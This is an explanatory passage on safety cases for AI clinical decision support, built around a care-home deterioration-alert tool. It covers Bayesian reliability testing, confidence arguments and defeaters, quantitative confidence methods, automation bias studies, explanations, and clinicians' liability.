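Unlike a confidence bound, Bayesian inference takes account of what the team knew before the test. The assessor expresses earlier beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. The prior is difficult to justify because few assessors have evidence for a probability at every possible failure rate.

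Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only what the evidence supports, then finds the worst result that any prior consistent with those statements could give. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that a failure probability is no more than one in 1,000, partly because the developers had to follow a strict safety standard.

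Suppose that this describes the service that delivers the care home's alerts to the senior carer's phone, and that the safety case must show that it loses no more than one alert in 100. The worst consistent prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly one in 1,000 and the other 10% just above one in 100. After *n* deliveries without a loss, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

0.9 × 0.999<sup>*n*</sup> / (0.9 × 0.999<sup>*n*</sup> + 0.1 × 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>).

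This reaches 95% after 83 deliveries, whereas the zero-failure rule requires 299. The two results differ slightly in meaning, since the first is a degree of belief and the second describes how often a procedure works. The reduction of more than 200 tests comes entirely from the initial 90%, so the safety case has to justify that figure.

If the service lost even one alert, the guaranteed confidence would fall to zero, and no number of later successes would restore it. The assessor's statement allows all of the 90% confidence to rest on the possibility that the service never fails, which the lost alert disproves. Responding to the objection that this is too pessimistic, Salako and Muhammad (2025) argue in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the result shows the assessor's stated beliefs were too vague to support the claim. An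 assessor who expects some failures needs evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

Conservative assumptions can greatly increase the testing required, even when they are combined with fuller prior beliefs about the failure rate. Salako and Muhammad calculate how many test cases software needs before there is a 99% probability that it will handle the next 46 without failure. An ordinary prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely requires 4,602 cases with no failures. One of their conservative priors, which agrees with the ordinary one on three broad ranges of failure rate, requires 46,861. If one case fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

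This version of the method suits parts of a system that should almost never fail, such as alert delivery, but not the prediction model, which is expected to miss some deteriorations. With a miss rate of 4%, the model's chance of catching all of the next 46 is only 15%. Salako and Muhammad give a more general formula that allows a limited number of future failures, but work out the solution in detail only for the case that allows none.

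The calculation for the alert service also assumes that deliveries succeed or fail independently. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative approach to tests that may be related. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can change the results significantly. Lost alerts probably come in runs, for instance when the wifi fails, so 83 successful deliveries on one quiet afternoon would be much weaker evidence than 83 spread over a month of day and night shifts.

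## How much confidence the whole argument deserves

Suppose that the care-home tool passes its test, with an upper bound of 5% on its miss rate. The bound concerns how often the tool errs. How far anyone should trust the argument built on it is a separate question, because the labels could be wrong, the residents in the test could differ from those in the home, or the reasoning could have a gap. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, show how such doubts affect risk:

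*R* = *P*<sub>ok</sub>*R*<sub>ok</sub> + (1 − *P*<sub>ok</sub>)*R*<sub>wrong</sub>.

Here *P*<sub>ok</sub> is the probability that the argument is correct, *R*<sub>ok</sub> is the risk if it is correct, and *R*<sub>wrong</sub> is the risk if it is wrong. If the tool would miss 5% of deteriorations when the argument is correct and 15% when it is wrong, a company that is 90% confident in the argument should expect the tool to miss 6%. Staff would catch half of these, leaving 30 uncaught deteriorations a year, which is more than the 25 the company allows. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can reliably estimate the company's 90% figure.

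### Assurance deficits and confidence arguments

An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that leaves a claim less than fully supported. For example, the maker may not know how many deteriorations are missing from the test records. Authors have often dealt with such gaps within the safety argument, where readers struggle to tell which parts show how people are protected and which only show why the evidence is believable. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposes a separate confidence argument to accompany the safety argument.

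In the care-home case, a fixed rule that raises an alert when blood oxygen is very low belongs in the safety argument because it protects residents. The qualifications of the clinicians who labelled the test records belong in the confidence argument because they give a reader some reason to believe the miss rate, though they don't make residents safer.

The two arguments are linked at assurance claim points, which authors mark on the diagram. As Burton and Herd explain, each point concerns a piece of context or evidence, or a step in the reasoning. A point on the test report would lead to an argument about its labels, and one on the main strategy to an argument that Claims 1 to 3 are enough. At each point, the author gives grounds for believing the assertion, identifies the deficits, and argues that they are too small to cause concern. The last task is the easiest to do badly, because an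 author who wants the tool approved can call almost any deficit small.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013) proposed that confidence in a safety case should rest on eliminating defeaters, an approach called eliminative argumentation. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt". Under this approach, one test that rules out a plausible failure can add more confidence than another hundred successful tests of a kind already run.

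The Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) lists three kinds of doubt, or "defeaters". A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support the claim even if the evidence is sound. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) use only two kinds, rebutting and undercutting.

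Four defeaters for the care-home argument might be as follows.

| Defeater | Type | Evidence that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The maker tested an earlier version of the software | Undermining | A record that the tested and installed versions are identical, or a repeat of the test |
| Far more residents here take beta blockers than in the test homes | Undercutting | Medicine records that show similar proportions, or a large enough test on residents who take them |
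| Staff overlook the same subtle deteriorations that the tool misses | Undercutting | A review of the tool's misses during a pilot, showing that staff noticed at least half in time |
| Staff check residents less often once they rely on alerts | Rebutting | Counts of bedside checks before and during the pilot, with no fall |

The first is a factual question that somebody could settle in an afternoon. The third is much harder to settle. If the pilot produced only 12 misses, staff would need to have caught ten of them to support "at least half" with 95% confidence. The fourth may be true. If it is, more evidence won't help, and the home will have to change something, for example by scheduling checks that don't depend on alerts.

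*Assurance 2.0* compares the search for defeaters to the search for hazards, and nobody can show that either search has found everything. This is a problem for Baconian probability, a measure sometimes used with eliminative argumentation, which reports how many known doubts a team has eliminated, such as three out of four. A team that thought of only three doubts could report three out of three. A team can also raise weak doubts in order to eliminate them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording each defeater's severity and the reason for including or dismissing it. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, expects new notations and tools to help less than a better process, in which authors look from the start for ways the system may be unsafe.

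### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, applies these ideas in a fixed order. Reviewers first check the logic. At each step, the lower claims must be enough to establish the upper one, subject to any conditions stated in a sideclaim, such as "the test homes resemble this home". Reviewers then look for defeaters, and consider putting numbers on the remaining doubt only after they have resolved them.

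To pass, an argument must be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the assessment. A tool can pass its statistical test without meeting this standard. For example, eight misses in 300 deteriorations just meet the care-home requirement, but if a review of the records then found one more miss, the upper bound on the miss rate would rise from 4.8% to about 5.2% and the claim would fail. One overlooked miss is entirely credible, so the argument is not indefeasible, and the maker would need more data or a wider margin.

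Some doubts always remain, and Bloomfield and Rushby sort them by risk. A significant doubt is above the threshold for concern, so the team must treat it as a defeater. A minor doubt is acceptable alone, but the number and combined severity of minor doubts must stay below the threshold. Ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks code might be tolerable when 100 would not. Negligible doubts do not matter even in large numbers. In the care home, one late set of readings might be minor, but if a third of evening readings were late, the tool would be working outside the conditions in which the maker tested it.

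Barrett and colleagues (2025) applied the method to an advanced AI system in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They treat a case as incomplete until the team has dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Since new threats can appear after deployment, they also propose a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first. The approach is demanding and sensible, but careful reviewers may still disagree about which new information is credible.

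### Putting numbers on confidence

Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate confidence in a top claim from confidence in the evidence. One uses **Bayesian networks**, which are diagrams in which each node is an uncertain statement and the arrows show which statements depend on which. An assessor gives the probability that each statement is true for every combination of true and false among the statements it depends on. Software then calculates the probability of the top claim.

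Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that has passed its tests. The specification may be wrong, and so may the oracle, the standard for judging whether each test result is correct. (In the care-home test, the labels are the oracle.) With the probabilities they chose, a faulty program would still pass 33% of the time, partly because the oracle is poor. Requiring good evidence that the specification is testable, which makes a sound oracle more likely, reduces this to 13%.

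In the original network, a program that passes testing is 99.5% likely to be correct. But the chosen probabilities made it 98.5% likely to be correct before any test, so most of the confidence came from the starting assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that their figures were "plucked from the air" and value the network mainly for showing how the parts depend on one another.

**Dempster–Shafer theory** lets an assessor leave part of a judgement open. For example, someone who sees a signal light through fog can give some weight to red, some to yellow and some to "red or yellow". For a claim in a safety case, the assessor divides the weight between true, false and unknown. Belief in the claim is the weight on true, and its plausibility is the weight on true plus the weight on unknown. This distinguishes evenly balanced evidence from a lack of evidence, whereas an ordinary probability of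 50% could mean either.

**Subjective logic** also divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. It adds a base rate, the probability to assume when there is no evidence. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, give the usual way to form an opinion from *r* favourable and *s* unfavourable observations:

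belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

For a test with 288 alerts and 12 misses, belief is 0.954, disbelief 0.040 and uncertainty 0.007. These values form an opinion about whether the tool will raise an alert for the next deterioration, but a reader could easily mistake them for 95% confidence that the tool meets its requirement. With a base rate of 0.5, the probability distribution behind the same opinion gives only about a 74% chance that the miss rate is 5% or lower.

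Herd and colleagues attach opinions to the links in an argument as well as to the evidence. For each link, the assessor states how strongly to believe the upper claim if the lower one is true, and if it is false. In their example, every link gives the upper claim a belief of 0.95 when the lower claim is true. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the top claim is only 0.86. With more realistic evidence, belief is 0.74, disbelief 0.05 and uncertainty 0.21. A GSN diagram alone would not show this loss of confidence.

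### Combining two claims about the care home

Suppose that an assessor forms these opinions.

| Claim | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool misses at most 5% of deteriorations | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Staff catch at least half of the deteriorations it misses | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The argument for the limit of 25 uncaught deteriorations needs both claims to be true. If the claims are independent, the confidence that both are true is 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%. If nobody knows how they are related, it could be anywhere from 60% to 70%. The lower figure is what remains after subtracting both doubts, 10% and 30%, from 100%. The upper figure is 70% because two claims together cannot be more probable than the weaker one alone.

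Other rules give very different answers.

| Rule | Relationship it assumes | Combined confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | Both claims must be true; any dependence is possible | At least 60% |
| Product | Both must be true; they are independent | 63% |
| AND in subjective logic (base rates of 0.5) | Both must be true; the evidence for each is independent | 67% |
| Average | Each claim covers a separate half of the possible problems | 80% |
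| Cumulative fusion in subjective logic | Both are independent evidence for a single claim | 86% |
| Maximum | One claim covers everything that the other covers | 90% |
| Dempster's rule | Both are independent evidence for a single claim | 96% |
| Product of doubts | Each independently removes doubts about a single claim | 97% |

Only the first three suit the care-home argument, because neither claim can make up for the failure of the other. The higher figures would be relevant if the two opinions came from separate tests of the tool's miss rate. Even then, the choice of method matters. Cumulative fusion in effect adds up the observations. The first opinion is equivalent to 36 observations for the claim and two against, and the second to 14 for and four against, so the total is 50 for and six against, and belief is 50/58, or 86%. Dempster's rule discards the combinations in which the two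 sources conflict and rescales the rest:

(0.9 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.7) = 0.96.

Bloomfield and Rushby show a similar spread for three claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%, where the combined confidence ranges from 55% to 99.7% depending on the rule used. They conclude that the assessor must choose the rule that matches the reasoning. For example, Barrett and colleagues' case included a claim that the developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. That required detecting an attack, revising the safety case and then removing the system, and the confidence in each stage was 48%, 81% and 56% respectively. Each figure assumes that the previous stage succeeded, so the correct rule is to multiply them, which gives 22%.

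Defeaters complicate the calculation. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) points out that in a purely qualitative review, a defeater either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged. But an assessor may only half believe a defeater, such as the claim that staff check residents less often. *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses subjective logic to carry belief, disbelief and uncertainty through an argument that still contains defeaters. *Certus* (2025), a language for assessing confidence, does something similar with degrees of confidence expressed in words, and checks each formula against 12 rules for handling defeaters.

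Bloomfield and Rushby would not calculate anything until the team had resolved the defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Their policy is safer when deciding whether to start using the tool, since a home can find out whether checks have become rarer by counting them. Once the tool is in use and new doubts appear faster than anyone can investigate them, a provisional figure could help the team decide which is most urgent.

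### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

The best-known criticism of these methods comes from NASA. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 published techniques and found counterexamples for nine. For two of the other three, they found no worked example they could reproduce, and the third's example did not lend itself to a counterexample.

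In one counterexample, a technique based on Dempster–Shafer theory rated the argument for a system with 21 hazards 80.1% sufficient when the evidence for every hazard was good. When the evidence for one hazard was replaced with evidence that was 90% *insufficient*, the rating fell only to 76.5%. In a care home, good evidence about 20 lesser hazards could similarly hide the fact that the tool misses most deteriorations.

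They then merged 19 of the well-controlled hazards into one, without changing the system or the quality of the evidence, and reported that the rating fell to 7.9%. This figure appears to be a mistake, because it equals the total for the three remaining hazards divided by 21 instead of by three. The technique's formula gives 55.5%. Even so, a fall from 76.5% to 55.5% is far too large when only the grouping of the hazards has changed.

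In another technique, based on Bayesian networks, reducing confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. The first outline of the care-home argument falsely assumed that an unanswered deterioration was the only serious hazard, and an assessor using this technique would hardly notice the error.

Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that the techniques work in practice. The best evidence was an experiment in which 31 master's students rated arguments on a five-point scale. The technique's results differed from the students' ratings by about as much as the students' own ratings differed when they repeated them. This is encouraging, but the experimenters had used the same data to tune the technique, and the students may have been wrong. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on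 these techniques to decide whether to put a critical system into service until there is strong evidence that the results are trustworthy.

### The case for numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the counterexamples involve arguments that should have failed before anyone calculated a score. Under Assurance 2.0, reviewers would already have rejected a claim supported by bad evidence. The completeness of the hazard list would be a sideclaim, and the result would be multiplied by the confidence in it. If confidence in the claims about individual hazards were 90%, overall confidence would be 89.9% with 99.9% confidence in completeness, and 76.5% with 85% confidence in completeness.

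This deals convincingly with the incomplete list. Weighting each hazard by its share of the total risk also solves the problem of merged hazards, because a merged hazard keeps the combined weight of its parts, though somebody has to estimate the shares. The answer to the 21-hazard example is less complete, because if reviewers accept 20 claims with 99% confidence and one with 70%, the average is still 97.6%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the product or the sum of doubts as an extra check, since one weak claim changes both substantially.

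Bloomfield and Rushby argue more generally that people who avoid numbers still have to balance cost against confidence, and often do so without stating how. A reviewer who reads both care-home claims and writes "confidence is high" has also assumed something about how the claims are related, but nobody can inspect that assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, before which decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" differently. They also give an example of numbers misleading people, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on risk estimates that were far too low although engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather.

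Graydon and Holloway accept that unaided judgement may be poor too, but they worry that readers will trust a number more than a verbal assessment of equally unknown quality. They suggest testing whether different assessors obtain similar results, whether the results stay stable across different acceptable arguments for one system, and whether low confidence goes with more accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby's report contains no such test. It shows that their method avoids known errors, but not that its answers are accurate. Practitioners are also doubtful. Herd and colleagues reported in 2026 that practitioners' main concerns are the extra effort and the lack of guidance on how to create and interpret the figures.

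Even advocates of confidence scores do not want a score to decide how much confidence an argument deserves. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that no single measurement can capture confidence. Burton and Herd conclude that a robust argument for machine learning needs both qualitative arguments and quantitative evidence, and that developers should keep refining it after deployment. They also note that overall confidence scores depend on reliable inputs and are subject to judgement.

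For the care-home tool, this means measuring what can be tested, such as missed deteriorations and lost alerts, and explaining in words why the test homes are similar and why the list of hazards is reasonably complete. An overall figure can still help the company decide what to study next. In the example above, halving the doubt about the tool would raise that figure from 63% to 66.5%, while halving the doubt about staff would raise it to 76.5%.

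## Claims that rely on staff to catch errors

The weaker of the two claims in the care-home argument was that staff catch at least half of the deteriorations the tool misses. Most safety cases for decision-support tools contain a claim like this, because a clinician or care worker is usually the last safeguard before a patient comes to harm. The claim may be a single line in a hazard log, such as "carer to use professional judgement", but it depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail on its own.

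### The parts of the claim

To catch a case the tool has missed, a carer has to notice that the resident looks ill, know enough to disagree with the tool, and have the time and authority to act. If each step has an 80% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, staff will catch only about 51% of misses. Every step becomes less likely if carers have come to depend on the tool.

| Assumption | How it could fail in the care home | Useful evidence |
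|---|---|---|
| The carer notices | The resident is dozing, and no alert prompts anyone to look again | Care notes from the hours before each missed deterioration |
| The carer knows enough to disagree | A new carer takes confusion caused by an infection for dementia | Simulated cases, with and without the tool |
| The carer has time | One senior carer is looking after 40 residents | Staffing records; timed drills on a night shift |
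| The carer has authority | Managers discourage calls to the doctor without an alert | The written policy; a count of calls made without an alert |
| The carer does not depend on the tool | Bedside checks become rarer over the first year | Counts of checks before the tool arrived and every few months since |

If the last assumption is wrong, the whole calculation can fail. The tool misses 50 deteriorations a year, so the company stays within its limit of 25 uncaught only if staff catch at least half. If staff come to rely on the tool and catch only a fifth, 40 go uncaught, even though the software and its test results have not changed. Improving the software can even increase the number that go uncaught. Suppose an update lowers the miss rate to 4%, and carers, who now see fewer mistakes, stop looking for them and catch only a fifth. Then 32 deteriorations a year would go uncaught, compared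 with 25 before the update.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it leads people to act on incorrect advice and to overlook problems the system fails to flag. The care-home hazard is of the second kind, which is probably harder to guard against because wrong advice at least gives staff something to question.

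Researchers know less about what makes the bias worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites some experiments in which people under time pressure relied on automation more and others in which they relied on it less. A care home therefore cannot assume that its staff will catch errors at the rate measured in a calmer or busier workplace.

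### Experiments with wrong advice

The best-known figures come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

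| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls are alarming, but they do not show how many errors radiologists would catch in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the AI was simulated. Nobody read the images without a suggestion, so part of each gap is due to the help that correct suggestions gave.

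*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, did compare readings with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated scans as unremarkable 19 times out of 30 without AI, but only seven times out of 30 when the software marked an aneurysm that was not there. Very experienced readers did so 19 times out of 30 in both conditions. The study had only nine readers, so a few individuals could account for the difference. Still, both experiments suggest that a safety case should not use results from senior specialists to support a claim about junior or agency staff.

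Intensive care doctors did much better in the simulation by Festor and colleagues, where they said they would stop 83% of unsafe drug doses. But the conditions helped them, because each doctor examined the patient and chose a dose before seeing the AI's advice, nobody hurried them, and they knew the tool had never been tested in live patient care. The figure rises to 92% if it includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion. Junior doctors did so in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%, so a safety case that uses the higher figure also has to show that a senior colleague is available, including at night. When a researcher playing the bedside nurse argued for the unsafe dose, two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in.

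The doctors would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If two in every 100 recommendations were unsafe, about one in 18 of those the doctors stopped would be unsafe. Some of the protection therefore came from a general readiness to reject advice, which would also deprive patients of some of the tool's benefit.

Training is the usual remedy. The University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* includes a requirement that staff receive training in core clinical skills and education about the limitations of AI. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in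 the advice on three of the cases.

Doctors who received AI advice containing errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The advice on half of their cases contained no errors, so the fall on the other half was probably larger. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician. The study had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but it clearly did not help enough for "staff have received training" to be good evidence that they catch errors.

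### False reassurance and silence

The experiment closest to the care-home tool involved remotely monitored patients. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes how Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to rate their concern for ten patients, some of whom were heading for an emergency. Good performance meant high concern for those patients and low concern for the rest. Accurate AI predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones made it more than 100% worse. The researchers recommend testing staff with good, mediocre and poor versions of an algorithm. This is sensible, because testing them only with a good version gives little evidence of how they cope when the algorithm fails.

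One possible remedy is for software to withhold doubtful predictions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this on 259 American clinicians. The clinicians read written cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination. Each worked through three cases without AI, then six with it. One group saw every prediction. For the other, the software hid all its wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. The table covers the predictions that the software would hide.

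| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The prediction, nearly always wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the message as a hint that the condition was absent, although they had ticked a box to confirm that it did not mean this. The miss rate rose by 13 points among those who had never used a decision-support tool and by two among those who had. Experience with such tools may help, but the experienced group also contained more physicians and fewer nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could also explain some of the difference.

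A runtime check that displays "unable to assess" might recover some of the care-home tool's misses, but the calculation of how many assumed that carers respond safely to the message. If they check such residents less carefully than they would have without the tool, the check will recover fewer misses than calculated. A firm instruction, such as "repeat the readings within 30 minutes", would at least let the home count how often carers follow it.

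A home can also measure the catch rate in a simulation. It could show carers realistic cases based on deteriorations the tool really missed, mixed with cases of healthy residents, and record which they would act on. To support with 95% confidence a claim that carers catch at least half of the tool's misses, they would have to catch at least 26 of 40 missed deteriorations, assuming the results are independent. The home should repeat the exercise after several months of use, because carers new to the tool have not had time to become dependent on it.

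### When staff and AI do better together

The strongest evidence for combining people and AI comes from breast screening. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. AI support also reduced reading work by 44%, with no significant increase in false positives.

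Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, are more relevant to a claim about misses because some of them are cancers that radiologists overlooked. They were 12% less common with AI, according to the *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The difference could be due to chance, but the radiologists' reliance on AI evidently did not cause a large increase in missed cancers.

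Results from diagnosis with large language models are more mixed. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to a large language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials. In one, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer. In the other, published in 2026, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in any of the three trials. When the software is more accurate than the person checking it, an override can easily introduce an error, and a safety case should count those errors as well as those staff correct.

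*A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial from 2026, is more encouraging about oversight. General cardiologists reported that 6.5% of responses from AMIE, Google's medical language model, contained clinically significant fabrications. The study found that cardiologists usually spotted them, and that cardiologists and AI together made fewer errors overall. However, because the 6.5% is based on the cardiologists' own reports, it excludes any fabrications they missed.

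Trials like MASAI are useful for a safety case because they count the misses that remain after both software and staff have done their work, so nobody has to estimate a catch rate. The care company could compare homes with and without the alert tool in the same way. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 25 uncaught deteriorations per 1,000 from a rate of 40, it would need about 2,200 deteriorations in each group. Collecting that data would take more than four years, and longer if homes differ much from one another. The company could not rely on other people's trials instead. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Home-Care and Community Nursing*, a 2026 review, found that the evidence in those settings was limited and mostly came from development, validation or early use.

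### Explanations as a control

Many safety cases argue that staff will catch errors because the software explains its recommendations. In theory, a doctor who sees that a dose recommendation rests on an out-of-date blood pressure reading can reject it. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia and colleagues examined the wider role of explanations, using a model that advises on taking patients off a ventilator. They concluded that explanations can provide valuable evidence for a safety case but cannot assure safety alone.

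Explanations are most convincing as evidence when developers use them before deployment. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes a pneumonia model that relied on X-ray features specific to certain hospitals. Another model predicted a lower risk of complications for patients with asthma because it did not account for the aggressive care they usually receive. A developer who sees what such a model relies on has time to investigate and correct it before staff use it to make decisions about patients.

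Explanations have had much less effect at the bedside. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the gaze of 19 of the doctors in the intensive care simulation. The AI's screen showed its recommendation with four explanations, including the patient data that had most influenced the recommendation and the predicted effect on short-term mortality. Doctors' eyes settled on the screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation rather than the explanations.

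The explanations received 94 fixations on average with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. This difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real one. Doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings did not correlate with how much they looked at them. Survey responses from staff who find the explanations helpful are therefore poor evidence that explanations help them catch errors.

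In the Ohio State study, notes on the relevant patient data had very little influence compared with a solid red bar showing the AI's prediction. *AI Consilium* describes an earlier trial by Jabbour's group in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites a study in which explanations made doctors agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, even when the explanations contained errors. On this evidence, a safety case can cite explanations as a way for developers to find faults, but should not count them as a bedside control until somebody has tested them with the staff concerned.

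### Designing the interaction

Designers can still make errors easier to catch. In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) used STPA, the method that examines who controls what, to study a clinician working with diagnostic software. The hazards they identified included relying on the AI too much and dismissing it altogether. They found 12 unsafe actions, such as accepting a diagnosis without checking it properly, and 22 scenarios that could lead to them. They derived six guidelines from these, but the guidelines are too general to test. The right-hand column shows how the care-home team might turn each one into a requirement.

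| Guideline | Possible requirement for the care-home tool |
|---|---|
| Make explanations clear | At least nine in ten carers can say which reading led to an alert |
| Show the system's status and reliability | The screen shows the time of the last readings and says when the tool cannot assess a resident |
| Offer more explanation on request | A carer can open the past week's readings from the alert |
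| Encourage suitable trust and reflection | In simulations, carers catch at least half of the tool's misses |
| Keep explanations consistent | The screen warns carers when two explanations conflict |
| Limit mental effort | The evening round takes no longer than it did before |

Inconsistency between explanation methods is a problem. Hagiwara and colleagues applied two common methods for highlighting the important parts of an image to 40 pictures of moles and melanomas. On average, only 13% of the total area that either method highlighted was highlighted by both. Two methods that rank medical concepts agreed better, with an average similarity of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. A clinician who saw only one highlighted image would not know that another method highlighted different areas.

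Hagiwara and colleagues' prototype displays an agreement score beside the AI's confidence in its diagnosis, and prompts clinicians to engage with the case. A language model also summarises the reasoning and suggests next steps, which could create a new source of over-reliance. They have not yet tested the design with clinicians. For now, a safety case can cite their analysis to help identify hazards and design ideas, but not as evidence that the design reduces errors.

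### Who is liable

A safety case that relies on staff to catch errors also affects who gets the blame when they miss one. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* that clinicians may absorb legal liability for software as a heat sink absorbs unwanted heat. Usually, a clinician can only accept a recommendation or replace it, often without knowing how the software reached it. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, included being "a potential liability sink" in his declared interests.

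The argument rests on how the law works in practice. A patient who sues a manufacturer under product liability has to prove a defect, which is difficult and expensive with opaque software. The law in England and Wales also appears not to treat software supplied without hardware as a product. A negligence claim against the clinician is easier. Under vicarious liability, the employer normally pays, but only if the clinician was at fault. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* adds that a lawsuit can harm clinicians professionally and personally even if they pay nothing, and that developers who expect to escape liability have little incentive to improve a profitable product.

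According to the 2026 guidance from NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, claims are far more likely to be against the treating NHS organisation than against the developer. NHS Resolution's existing indemnity schemes cover care that involves AI, including unapproved use by staff in the course of their employment, but they do not pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence. NHS bodies should ensure that their contracts require manufacturers to hold enough indemnity cover and give a clear route for recovering money. Otherwise, the NHS body may have to bear the cost itself.

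NHS Resolution also says that clinicians should "always" check the results of an AI process before making a clinical decision. This is a reasonable professional duty, but a safety case should not cite it as evidence that checks find errors. NHS Resolution says that courts have not yet settled the standard of care for clinicians who use AI. It expects disputes over whether the clinician relied on the tool appropriately, whether staff used it in line with guidance and training, and whether anyone disregarded its known limitations. A safety case records such limitations, so it could become evidence in court. If it states that the tool may miss more deteriorations in residents with dementia, a care home that made no extra checks on those residents would find it hard to defend itself.

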